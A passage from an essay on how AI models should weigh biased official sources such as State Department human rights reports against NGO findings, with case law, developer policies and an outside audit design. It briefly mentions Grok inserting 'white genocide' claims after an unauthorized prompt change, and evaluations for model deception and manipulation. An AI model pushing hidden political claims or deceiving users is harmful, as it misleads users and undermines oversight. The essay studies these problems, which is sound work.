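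The label should give the publisher and date, which stay true, and leave out verdicts such as "state-controlled." Verdicts can change, as the one on Voice of America's parent agency did, and a developer can't easily correct them once a model has trained on them.

Copied text is the main obstacle to labeling training data by source. If a blog reprints a government statement without credit, the label will name the blog. In the Chinese data, most pages that matched official text came from outside known government and news sites, so labels based on web addresses would attribute most of the state's wording to other sources. Developers could search for copied passages, as Waight and colleagues did, but they would first need a large collection of official texts. Labels also don't determine how a model should answer when a user asks a question without naming a source.

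A model could learn when to trust an official source from examples of claims that later evidence confirmed or refuted. For instance, a developer could pair the State Department's account of Guatemala in 1982 with the truth commission's findings, and train the model to predict which of the department's statements the findings supported. With enough cases, the model might learn that the department tended to excuse friendly governments but was more believable when it criticized them.

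Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly use their own reliability ratings, so training would have to reward a model for using a source's record in its final answer.

Good examples are scarce, and most come from truth commissions and declassified documents. A model trained on them would see many cases where a government had understated abuse and few where an NGO had exaggerated it, so it might learn to distrust every official reassurance. It could also apply what it learned from cases in the 1980s to reports written under very different instructions.

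### State news and government reports of record

Chinese state media mostly promote the Chinese government, in large volumes of repetitive text that other websites copy. By contrast, the State Department's Country Reports are an annual government record that gives much more detail about specific cases and covers only other countries. Their political bias appears in how they treat allies and rivals, so a model trained on them might describe El Salvador too favorably without describing the United States more favorably.

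Neither Waight and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from reports like the Country Reports, so their findings apply only by analogy. Waight and colleagues did run a small study of vaccination schedules, which are official information but not news. The results suggested that public health bodies can also influence models' answers, again mostly in languages spoken mainly in one country. Human rights reports differ from vaccination schedules, however, because they make claims about disputed events rather than giving instructions.

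Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. The Country Reports fit only partly. They repeat stock phrases. For example, in the edition covering 2024, the department used almost the same sentence to clear El Salvador and Hungary of significant abuses. But the reports are in English, which has far more text from other sources.

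Official text competes with far more writing from other sources on some countries than on others. English readers can find thousands of articles about prisons in El Salvador, but perhaps only a few about prisons in a small country that foreign journalists rarely visit. For the second country, the State Department's chapter and copies of it could make up much of a model's training data on the subject, even though the reports are a tiny share of English text.

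Researchers could test this by adapting the Llama experiment. They could further pretrain one copy of an open model on State Department chapters and another on Amnesty's entries for the same countries and years, then ask both about prisons, torture and police killings. If the first copy were milder than the second only about US allies, it would have picked up the department's political bias. If it were milder about every country, the cause might only be the department's writing style.

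## What rule should a model follow when an official source is biased?

A model should weight an official report by country, topic and edition, and by whether each claim suits the government making it. When it lacks the information to do that, it should attribute the claim and explain why the sources differ. The evidence on the Country Reports supports this approach over four simpler rules: defer to official sources, attribute every claim without weighing it, discount official claims by a fixed amount, or distrust official sources in general. Each simpler rule has an advantage, though, and this approach is probably the easiest of the five to abuse.

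### Deferring to official sources

The State Department has embassy officers who can visit prisons and question witnesses, which a language model can't do. Its PTS scores are also within one level of Amnesty's about 97% of the time, so a model that followed the department everywhere would usually give much the same answer as one that followed Amnesty. Always following the department would also make the model's behavior predictable, and its developer wouldn't have to decide which governments to trust.

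The remaining cases include some of the worst abuses. A model that deferred to the official source would have told users in 1982 that killings in Guatemala's cities had fallen sharply, even though that was the worst year of a genocide there. It would also have changed its answer about Salvadoran prisons between the chapters covering 2023 and 2024, whether or not the prisons had changed.

A model also can't simply defer to official sources when they conflict. The Russian and Ukrainian governments disagree about Crimea, and the State Department has given conflicting assessments of how dangerous one region of Honduras is. A developer could tell the model to prefer one government, but would then have to explain that choice to users in other countries.

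Democratic accountability gives other parts of the US government a reason to grant the State Department's view special standing, but it isn't evidence that the view is accurate. A defender of deference could argue that official errors have a political remedy, since Congress can question the department and voters can replace the administration, while nobody elected Amnesty or the company that built the model. But Salvadoran prisoners, whom those errors can affect, can't vote in US elections.

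### Attributing every claim and stopping there

If a model writes that the State Department reported no significant abuses, the sentence is true even if the report is wrong. Attribution also lets users judge the claim for themselves, and they may know the country better than the model does. It works even when nobody knows which source is wrong, as with the long-running gap between the State Department's and Amnesty's reports on Israel.

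But a user can weigh two sources only if they know something about them. Someone who reads that the department found no abuses and Amnesty found torture might reasonably conclude that the truth is in between, or that nobody knows. To avoid this false balance, the user would need to know how the department had just changed its reports, and few do.

Attribution doesn't help with omissions either, because a missing section contains no claim to attribute. It also doesn't suit every task. If a researcher asks a model to fill in a spreadsheet with one column for torture and a row for each of 190 countries, writing "sources differ" in every contested row would be little use.

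The natural fix is for the model to attribute the claims and add the facts a reader needs to judge them, such as the edition, the change in format and the department's relations with the country. Choosing those facts is already a form of weighting. The only difference from specific weighting is that the model stops before drawing a conclusion, which is right when the evidence doesn't support one.

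### Discounting by a fixed amount

Under a fixed discount, the model would give every claim in a Country Report, say, 80% of the weight it would give the same claim from a neutral source. The developer could publish the number, and critics could dispute it. The developer wouldn't have to judge whether a particular government was in favor in Washington that year.

A fixed discount can't correct the State Department's bias, because the direction of the bias differs between countries. Amnesty was harsher than the department on Saudi Arabia but less harsh on Nicaragua. A fixed discount also weakens the department's most valuable statements. An admission against interest, such as the one about Colombian soldiers and paramilitaries, should get more weight than an ordinary claim.

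Statisticians would offer a better defense of a crude rule, which is that it can beat a refined one when data are scarce. A developer who wanted a separate weight for each of 196 countries, ten topics, and two directions (accusation and reassurance) would need 3,920 weights for a single edition. The PTS comparison for 1976 to 2012 found only about 150 cases in which the department and Amnesty differed by more than one level, and in most of those nobody has established who was right. Weights estimated from so little evidence would mostly reflect noise. This is a good argument against a large table of trust scores, but a developer could still use a few broad distinctions that the evidence supports well.

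### Weighting the particular claim

In practice, then, specific weighting has to be a short procedure:

1. Check whether the edition covers the subject. If it doesn't, treat its silence as almost no evidence.
2. Identify the reporting government's interests in that country when it released the report, from public facts such as agreements, votes and officials' statements.
3. Ask whether the claim suits those interests. Give more weight to claims that cut against them and less to claims that serve them.
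4. Look for other evidence, and find out whether it comes from a separate investigation or repeats the same one.
5. State a conclusion only as firmly as the evidence allows, name the main source that disagrees, and give the reason for discounting it.

The procedure follows from the evidence that the department's leniency changes with a country's usefulness to Washington.

The weak step is identifying interests, because someone can invent a motive for almost any statement. The department's praise for an ally can be explained as protecting a friend, and its criticism as applying pressure, so a model that reasoned this way could dismiss any statement. A model could also make an honest mistake. For example, it could easily take the department's criticism of British speech laws for a statement against interest.

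The best protection is to identify the source's interests before reading its finding. A developer could have one copy of the model classify US relations with a country at the time of release, without seeing the chapter, and have another copy use that classification to weigh the chapter's claims. When the classification is unclear, the model should give no extra weight to the direction of a claim and should instead attribute the claim, with reasons. This would prevent the model from choosing a motive to fit the conclusion, though some room for bias would remain.

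### Distrusting official sources in general

Governments control prisons, police and often the press, so they can commit abuses and hide them. In controlled tests, most models favored government agencies over other sources when they had no evidence of which was right. A general instruction to distrust official claims could offset that tendency, and would be most useful in countries where independent reporting has almost disappeared.

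It would also discard much sound information, such as the department's account of crimes against Uyghurs. For a small country that few journalists visit, the department's chapter may be the most detailed record available. NGOs also make mistakes, and a model that distrusted only governments would have repeated Amnesty's unsupported figure for rapes of migrants in Mexico.

Only a rule that responds to an official report's quality gives its writers a reason to improve it. If a model distrusted all official reports equally, or deferred to them all, honest and dishonest reports would have the same influence on its answers. Nobody knows, though, whether governments care enough about models' answers for this to matter.

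A more moderate version starts with distrust but lets independent corroboration overcome it. This is sensible for a government's claims about its own conduct, but the Country Reports cover other governments, and the department often has no reason to mislead anyone about them.

### Were there significant abuses in El Salvador in 2024?

The five rules give these answers:

| Rule | Likely answer | Main problem |
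|---|---|---|
| Defer | No, the State Department found no credible reports | The same chapter cites reports of executions and disappearances |
| Attribute only | The department found none; Amnesty documented torture | The user can't tell how to weigh them |
| Fixed discount | Probably | It weakens the chapter's denial and its admissions equally |
| Weight the claim | Yes, though the extent of some abuses is uncertain | It depends on judging US interests correctly |
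| General distrust | Yes | It also discards the useful evidence in the chapter |

Three of the rules lead to "yes" or close to it, so this case alone can't show which is best. The model's reasons matter as much as its answer, because a model that distrusted every government would also reject the department's favorable report on a country where prison conditions were good.

In its summary, the department denied only that there were credible *reports* of significant abuses, which readers can check without knowing what happened inside any prison. Amnesty had published such reports, and the department itself cited others later in the chapter. The summary is defensible only if none of these reports was credible or none of the abuses was significant, and the department argued neither.

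The department also had a reason to be lenient, because El Salvador was accepting deportees from the United States by the time the chapter came out. The chapter covered 2024, but what matters is the department's interests when it edited and released the chapter. A model should therefore give little weight to the reassuring summary and more to the admissions below it.

Some evidence comes from neither the department nor Amnesty. In March 2022 El Salvador declared a state of emergency that suspended some protections for people under arrest, and the legislature kept renewing it throughout 2024. In November 2024 President Nayib Bukele said that the government had already released about 8,000 people and would release all the innocent. Bukele had reason to play down wrongful arrests, so his statement is strong evidence that there were many. But it covers arrests since 2022, so it doesn't show how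 many wrongful arrests took place in 2024.

The evidence on torture is less direct. It comes mostly from former prisoners, relatives and the groups that interview them, because outsiders have had little access to the prisons. It is enough to conclude that torture occurred, but not to estimate what share of prisoners suffered it.

A model following the procedure might write: "Yes. Human rights groups documented arbitrary detention, torture and inhumane prison conditions in 2024, under a state of emergency that began in 2022. The summary of the US State Department's report says there were no credible reports of significant abuses, but the same report cites alleged killings and disappearances, and the department had removed its earlier material on prisons. It is uncertain how common torture was. The report also says gang violence was at a historic low."

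The last sentence belongs in the answer because many Salvadorans credit the crackdown with making them safer, and a user judging the government's record would want to know that. The sentence doesn't count against the finding of abuse, because a government can both reduce gang violence and torture prisoners.

### What asylum courts have done

American judges have faced a version of this problem for decades, because asylum seekers often contradict the State Department's account of their country. Some rulings come close to deference. In *Rojas v. INS* (1991), a federal appeals court approved using the department's reports and described them as perhaps the best resource on political conditions abroad. In *Matter of H-L-H- & Z-Y-Z-* (2010), the Board of Immigration Appeals called them highly probative and usually the best source. Another court later vacated part of that decision on other grounds.

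Other judges have warned against relying on them too much. In *Gramatikov v. INS* (1997), the appeals court in Chicago noted a long-standing concern that the department goes easy on countries the United States wants good relations with. The appeals court in New York went further in *Chen v. INS* (2004). It praised the expertise behind the reports but held that immigration judges can't assume the reports give the most accurate picture, because the department has to avoid damaging relations with other countries, especially major powers. Judges must also consider contrary evidence and the applicant's own circumstances.

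Together, these decisions allow a judge to start from the Country Report but not to rely on it alone. The same rule is a reasonable starting point for a model, but a model differs from a judge in two ways that both favor more skepticism.

Courts have institutional reasons, unrelated to accuracy, to defer to official sources. In *M.A. v. INS* (1990), a Salvadoran man argued that he would face persecution for refusing to serve in an army that human rights groups had condemned. The appeals court in Richmond was unwilling to let private groups' reports decide such a case. It worried that these groups have their own agendas, and that judges would be taking foreign policy decisions away from Congress and the president. A model doesn't make foreign policy when it answers a question about El Salvador, so the second concern doesn't apply to it.

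An asylum hearing also has two sides, so if the department's chapter leaves out torture, the applicant's lawyer can submit Amnesty's report. (Many applicants have no lawyer, which is one reason the shortened chapters worry asylum groups.) When a person asks a model a question, usually nobody presents the contrary evidence, so the model has to look for it.

### What developers and the US government currently require

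*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models, comes closest to rejecting deference outright. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. They also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. A model that quoted only the summary line on El Salvador would seem to break that rule, even if the quotation were accurate.

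The same document says that on political questions, Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, while keeping its facts accurate and complete. It treats answers kept vague to avoid controversy as dishonest. Under these instructions, Claude may attribute claims to their sources when the evidence is divided, but may not use attribution to avoid stating what the evidence clearly shows. The instructions don't explain how to decide whether a disagreement between a government report and an NGO report means the evidence is divided. Askell and Carlsmith mention that Anthropic might write more specific guidance on weighting search results.

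The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives similar guidance. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to rely on evidence from reliable sources and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. It lists selective emphasis and omission as ways a model could improperly steer a user, and warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. Its passages on objectivity set no special rule for government sources, so the model has to decide whether a Country Report is reliable.

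Acceptance and evidential support can also conflict. Many courts and officials accept the Country Reports, which would justify giving the department's view of El Salvador considerable space, but the evidence for its summary line is poor. For this kind of question a model should go by the evidence, since the reports gained their wide acceptance largely through earlier editions.

OpenAI has since replaced that version with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, which reorganizes the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them and judges the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A conflict between two respected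 human rights reports would be a useful example of a difficult case.

xAI has taken a more combative approach with its model Grok. The instructions it published in July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This is general distrust applied to journalism. The instruction didn't mention governments, and a model that distrusted news reports while trusting official ones would have been badly placed to notice what the department left out about El Salvador.

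A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking," requires a model to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

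Neither condition requires a model to agree with the government's publications. The instruction to acknowledge contradictory information supports telling users that the State Department and Amnesty disagree. But an official might read the order differently.

### Would developers impose their own politics?

Deciding that a government slants what it says about its allies is a political judgment, and a company that makes it for millions of users has a great deal of influence. A short piece of hidden text can push a political claim on many people, as happened in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions and started publishing them.

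Search rankings and training data give sources some weight even if a developer refuses to set any, so refusing doesn't avoid the problem. If a model defers to the State Department, its answers reflect the politics of whoever runs the department. The developer can choose only whether to set the weights deliberately and whether to disclose how.

Publishing the rule is therefore the most important safeguard. Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic may use some of its specific guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. That may be harmless for advice on coding style, but a rule about which governments to believe should be public. It should also rely on general tests, such as whether a claim serves the speaker's interests, and never on a list of disfavored governments or parties. The same tests would then apply to the Biden administration's chapters on Israel and the Trump administration's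 chapter on El Salvador.

There is a case for developers to set a fairly firm rule on biased official sources. Askell and Carlsmith generally favor good judgment over strict rules, but accept that rules make sense where their absence "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation." Governments that know models read their reports have such an incentive.

Developers already test for political fairness. Anthropic has released an evaluation that uses prompts across hundreds of political stances, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4. But treating political stances alike differs from weighting sources accurately. If one side's official report is less accurate, a model that gave both sides' reports equal credit would look fair but mislead its users.

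### Could governments punish a discount?

They could, and the procurement order gives the US government one way to do it. The order tells agencies to write its two conditions into their contracts and to charge a vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke those conditions. An official who disliked a model's answer on El Salvador could call the discount a partisan judgment. Other governments have cruder methods, such as blocking a service.

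The order also directs that vendors should be able to meet the neutrality condition by disclosing information such as a model's instructions, specifications and evaluations. A developer could therefore defend itself by publishing its source rule and showing that the rule treats both parties' administrations alike. This might not stop a determined official, but it would make the complaint much harder to defend than if the developer had kept its source weights private.

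A developer could instead have its model give less weight to statements from every government except those able to hurt the developer's business. The model would then soften its answers about governments that were useful to its developer, which is the kind of bias it is supposed to correct. Askell and Carlsmith list political harm to Anthropic among the costs Claude should consider, but also say that Claude shouldn't favor the company's interests when deciding how to help users. Those two instructions could conflict here, and the second should take priority, because a user who asks about torture can't know that the answer depends on a sales contract.

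### Do NGOs face the same test?

A model has to apply the same rule to NGOs as to official sources, or the rule is just a preference for NGOs. The judges in *M.A. v. INS* were right that human rights groups have agendas, even if that was a poor reason to set aside the groups' findings. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. That passage is mainly about discrimination between people, but the principle suits organizations as well.

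Amnesty has an interest in attention, donations and its standing with supporters. A model should therefore be more careful with a striking statistic in a campaign report than with a detailed account of named prisoners, and it should give extra weight to an Amnesty finding that a much-criticized government has improved. Amnesty also pays more attention to prominent countries, so a model should treat a short entry on an obscure one as weak evidence that conditions there are good.

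A model can apply the same test to two sources and get different results. The evidence that the State Department's reports followed US interests is stronger than the evidence that Amnesty exaggerated. Discounting both equally to look fair would ignore what researchers found. If Amnesty began to protect a major donor, or cut its reports by two-thirds for political reasons, the model should discount its findings as it would the State Department's.

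### What evidence can settle, and what it can't

Researchers can settle the factual parts of the dispute, such as whether a report's tone changes with a government's usefulness, whether an edition dropped a subject, and whether two reports rely on the same investigation. They could also compare the five rules by giving models old reports on cases that truth commissions later resolved and checking which rule brought the models closest to the findings. Nobody seems to have done this. Because later evidence exposes hidden abuses more often than false accusations, the researchers would need to include cases in which the accusation proved false.

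Evidence can't determine how to trade one kind of mistake against another. Let p be the probability that a government is committing severe abuse, M the cost of missing it and A the cost of a false accusation. Treating the government as abusive has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and treating it as not abusive has an expected cost of p × M. Acting on the accusation is the better choice when

p > A / (A + M)

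If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the abuse is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. US asylum law also sets a low threshold. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the Supreme Court indicated that even a one-in-ten chance of persecution can make a fear of it well-founded, since sending someone back to be tortured is far worse than admitting someone who would have been safe. An editor would want a much higher threshold before printing that a named officer ordered torture.

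Two users can therefore look at the same evidence on El Salvador and reasonably act differently. A model should give its best estimate of how likely the abuse is and let the asylum lawyer and the editor apply their own standards, rather than answer "yes" or "no" using a threshold it doesn't disclose. When it must decide by itself, as when filling in the spreadsheet, it should state the threshold it used.

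What counts as an "abuse" also depends partly on values, as the State Department's new instructions on abortion and diversity programs show. A model can check whether a country has a hate speech law and how many people police arrested under it. Whether the law violates human rights depends on how one weighs free expression against protection from hatred, and better data about the State Department's past accuracy won't resolve that. On such questions, the model should state the facts directly and attribute the judgment to whoever made it.

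## How could outsiders audit a model's source weighting?

A small team can test much of a model's source weighting without the developer's help, because most tests only require control over what the model reads and is asked. Researchers have tried most of these tests on invented sources, news outlets and state media, but nobody seems to have run the full set on human rights reports.

| Step | What the auditors change | What they measure |
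|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source named on an identical claim | Change in how often the model accepts the claim |
| 2 | Also the country, a US ally or a rival | Difference between that change for allies and for rivals |
| 3 | The edition of the Country Report that the model reads | Share of answers that reverse, beyond chance variation |
| 4 | The language of the question | Share of language pairs with the same answer |
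| 5 | Nothing | Share of cases that match the developer's stated rule |

The auditors should write down these outcomes before they collect any answers, because a team that looks at the answers first can nearly always find something that resembles favoritism.

### Step one: swap the name on a claim

Suppose the claim is that guards at a certain prison beat detainees in 2024. The auditors give the model this claim attributed to the State Department, attributed to Amnesty and with no source, each time in a new conversation, and ask whether the guards beat detainees. They count the claim as accepted if the model states the beatings as fact, but not if it only says who alleged them. The outcome is the acceptance rate under the State Department's name minus the rate under Amnesty's. Comparing each rate with the rate for the unattributed claim shows which name changed the model's answers.

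The countries have to be real because the next step depends on US alliances, but the prisons and incidents should be invented so that the answers can't be in the model's training data. The wording must also stay identical, since a model might recognize the department's prose even without its name. Schuster and colleagues put their claims in plain tables for this reason.

Auditors who show a model two conflicting claims side by side should test both orders. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger tendency to choose by position tended to show weaker source preferences, so this tendency can hide a source preference.

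Auditors should also ask some of the questions through the public app, in an ordinary user's words. Khan and colleagues recommend auditing models under conditions close to real use, because how a model ranks sources when asked directly often differs from what it chooses in a task.

### Step two: compare allies with rivals

An average over all countries can hide the behavior that matters most. This table shows how often two invented models accept a reassuring claim, such as a statement that prisons met international standards:

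| | Ally: State Department | Ally: Amnesty | Rival: State Department | Rival: Amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 70% | 60% |

Model A favors the department by 10 points on allies and 11 on rivals. The difference is −1, so it defers to the department about equally for both groups. Model B discounts the department by 15 points on allies and favors it by 10 on rivals, a difference of −25. If the auditors averaged over both groups, Model B would seem to have almost no source preference (−2.5 points), although only Model B adjusts for the department's interests.

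The auditors then repeat the test with accusations. A model that weights claims by the department's interests should now give the department's name more weight when the accusation is against an ally than when it is against a rival. This distinguishes it from a model that distrusts everything the department writes about allies, which would discount accusations against them too.

Auditors also need to sort the countries by their relations with Washington before the test, using public evidence such as UN votes in the year of release. They should leave out countries whose relations were mixed, as Britain's were in 2025.

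### How many answers the audit needs

The number depends on the smallest difference that the auditors want to detect. For two separate groups of answers, or "arms," a standard formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of answers in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will show a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80%. For a move from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers per arm. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per arm.

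Comparing allies with rivals takes more answers because it combines the random error from four arms. If the acceptance rates are all near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference between the two gaps takes about 784 answers per arm, or 3,136 in total, compared with 770 for the simple swap.

These figures assume that every answer is independent, and repeated answers to one question aren't. They share the same wording, the same country and whatever the model associates with both. If the auditors asked one question 385 times, they would learn a great deal about that question and almost nothing about the model's general behavior. The usual correction is:

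effective number of answers = total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the auditors ask 77 questions five times each, for 385 answers. The effective number of independent answers is 385 / 3, or about 128. Repeating the same 77 questions more times could never raise it above 154. Asking 231 questions five times each would be enough to raise it to 385.

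A hundred questions about Saudi Arabia also mostly show how a model treats Saudi Arabia, and the United States has a limited number of close allies. Auditors can account for this with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of countries at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Schuster and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 draws.

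The test needs fewer questions if each one is asked under both names, because the two answers can be compared directly. If swapping the names moves the model toward accepting the claim on 15% of questions and away from it on 5%, about 155 questions, each asked twice, would be enough to detect the net shift of ten percentage points.

An audit with many tests will also produce false alarms. If a team ran 50 tests on models with no source preference, it should expect two or three significant results at the 5% level. Schuster and colleagues used a correction that makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, and reported only results that were significant for at least 10 of their 13 models.

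### Step three: replace one edition with the next

Auditors can use the State Department's sudden change of format as an experiment. With search turned off, they give the model a country's chapter covering 2023 and ask a fixed list of questions. They then start a new conversation, still without search, and ask the same questions with the same country's chapter covering 2024.

The auditor measures how often the model's answers reverse between editions of the chapter, for example from "prisoners were abused" to "prisoners were not abused," and subtracts how often they reverse when the model gets the same edition twice. If 18% of answers reverse between editions and 4% reverse by chance, the new edition accounts for 14 percentage points.

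Auditors can take topics for several countries from the National Immigration Project's comparison charts. The group made them for asylum lawyers to use in court, so the auditors should check the charts against the chapters and add topics on which little changed.

What a reversal shows depends on the topic. The new edition has no section on the treatment of LGBTQ people, for example, so a model that switches to "no abuse" there has treated a missing section as evidence of no abuse. A reversal on Hungary is harder to judge, because the department did make a new claim. The model's answer should at least mention that the department's account changed.

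Conditions may also have changed between 2023 and 2024, which the auditors can check by repeating the test with Amnesty's entries for the same two years. If the answers reverse with the department's chapters but not with Amnesty's, the department's editing probably caused the reversals. The auditors can then give the model both organizations' reports at once to see whether Amnesty's prevent the reversals. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in their territorial experiment, but they say it still needs to be repeated with newer models.

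### Step four: repeat the questions in other languages

For this step, the auditors can use Li and colleagues' measure of consistency, which is the share of language pairs for which the model gives the same answer in both languages. Four languages make six pairs. If a model says "yes" in English, Spanish and French but "no" in Hungarian, three of the six pairs agree, so its consistency is 50%.

To find the cause of a disagreement, the auditors should run the questions with search off, with the same documents supplied in every language, and with search on. A disagreement with search off must come from training. If it appears only with search on, the model probably found different pages in each language.

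Graders should see the answers translated into one language, without labels, as they did in the study by Waight and colleagues. Native speakers should also check the questions, because "no credible reports" could easily become the stronger claim "no reports" in translation.

Consistency alone is no proof of good weighting. A model that repeated the department's summary on El Salvador in every language would score 100%.

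### Step five: compare behavior with the published rule

Before seeing any results, two people who know the developer's published rule should separately write down how they expect a model following it to answer each test case. Anthropic instructs Claude to follow the evidence even when it contradicts official bodies, so they can predict that Claude won't state the department's summary on El Salvador as fact when it also has Amnesty's findings. They can't clearly predict from that instruction how Claude will handle a disputed claim about Israel.

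The auditors then report how often the model matched the predictions, and how often the two readers disagreed on what the rule predicted. Suppose the readers agree on 120 of 200 cases, and the model matches 90 of those. The model followed the rule in 75% of the cases where the readers agreed, but the rule gave no clear guidance in 40% of all cases. Without the second figure, a developer could get a good score by publishing a vague rule.

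Asking the model whether it follows the rule is no substitute, because models' stated source preferences often differ from their behavior.

### Tests of whether models support everyone's rights equally

The nearest existing audit on human rights tests how models treat groups of people rather than how they weight sources. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 4,738 questions such as "Should Kurds have the right to a fair hearing?" The questions are based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and cover 205 national and stateless groups. Since the declaration gives everyone the same rights, a model should say yes to every question.

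An answer counted as hedging only if two grader models agreed that it brought in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups and Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.4%. No model hedged on slavery or torture. Hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections. Adding "Given their history" to the questions made every model hedge more.

For four of the seven models, hedging depended significantly on the group. Javed and colleagues also conclude that the group's identity mattered more than characteristics such as statelessness or conflict, but their comparison is unreliable because they used Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1 that tends to be higher when there are more categories. With this many answers, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.21 for 205 groups, but only about 0.01 for two categories, stateless or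 not. Several of their values for identity are no higher than 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro's value for hedging was 0.31, which is still strong evidence that its hedging depended on the group.

This test can't measure source weighting, because a model could affirm that Salvadorans have a right not to be tortured and still accept a report that nobody tortured them. Equal answers are also the wrong goal for questions about conditions, which differ between countries. But the parity questions make a good control. If a model hedges about everything related to a country, its caution about an official report on that country may have nothing to do with the source.

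The grading method is useful too. The auditors could remove the source names from each answer so that the graders' own preferences don't affect the result, have two models from competing companies grade it, and have people check a sample.

### What companies disclose about training data

Outside tests can show that a model favors a source, but seldom why. The cause could lie in the training text, and EU law now requires companies to publish some information about that text. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) tells developers of general-purpose models to list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that keep training a model on new data should update its summary at least every six months. Since August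 2, 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

A list of the websites in a model's training data could confirm that the model was trained on both the State Department's website and Amnesty's. It couldn't show how much weight each received, because the European Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. It would also miss State Department text copied onto other websites.

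Companies have disclosed less than the template asks for. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. If auditors knew the version, they could search the archive for the Country Reports and count the copies, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

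Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquires training data. The company had named only broad categories, such as public information on the internet and material from partners.

Amnesty could also ask developers about its own reports. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from a particular website. Auditors would have a weaker basis for asking about the State Department's reports, because those have no US copyright.

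### System prompts and search logs

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's question. When a developer publishes its system prompt, as xAI does for Grok, auditors can check it for rules about governments or the media. They can also run the model with the same system prompt through the developer's programming interface and compare the answers with those in the public app. A large difference would suggest that something else, such as the search system or an unpublished instruction, affects the app's answers.

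For answers that use search, auditors need to know what the model searched for, which pages came back and in what order, which passages it received, and which ones it cited. Users usually see only the citations. If an answer about El Salvador cites only the State Department, the model may have ignored Amnesty's report or never received it. Developers could provide logs for the auditors' own test accounts without revealing anything about other users.

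EU rules don't require developers to disclose the documents their models retrieve, though developers can do so voluntarily. The European Commission acknowledges that these documents may influence answers significantly, but it left them out of the mandatory parts of its disclosure template because the law refers to training.

### Would the new outside assessors look at source weighting?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organizations work inside their companies. These assessors could in principle see the training mix, unpublished guidelines and search systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories.

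OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers model alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

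Neither company lists source weighting among the subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. That review might cover a model that deliberately hid evidence against a government, but probably not one that gave the State Department too much weight because of its training text.

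The scope of embedded evaluation could still grow, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An outside team could ask the assessors whether the company keeps a list of trusted or distrusted governments, whether its search system ranks government websites higher, and whether any instruction about official sources has changed since the last audit. METR or Transluce could answer these questions without publishing the training mix, and an answer from either would be better evidence than the company's own assurance.

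### Wikipedia's public list of source judgments

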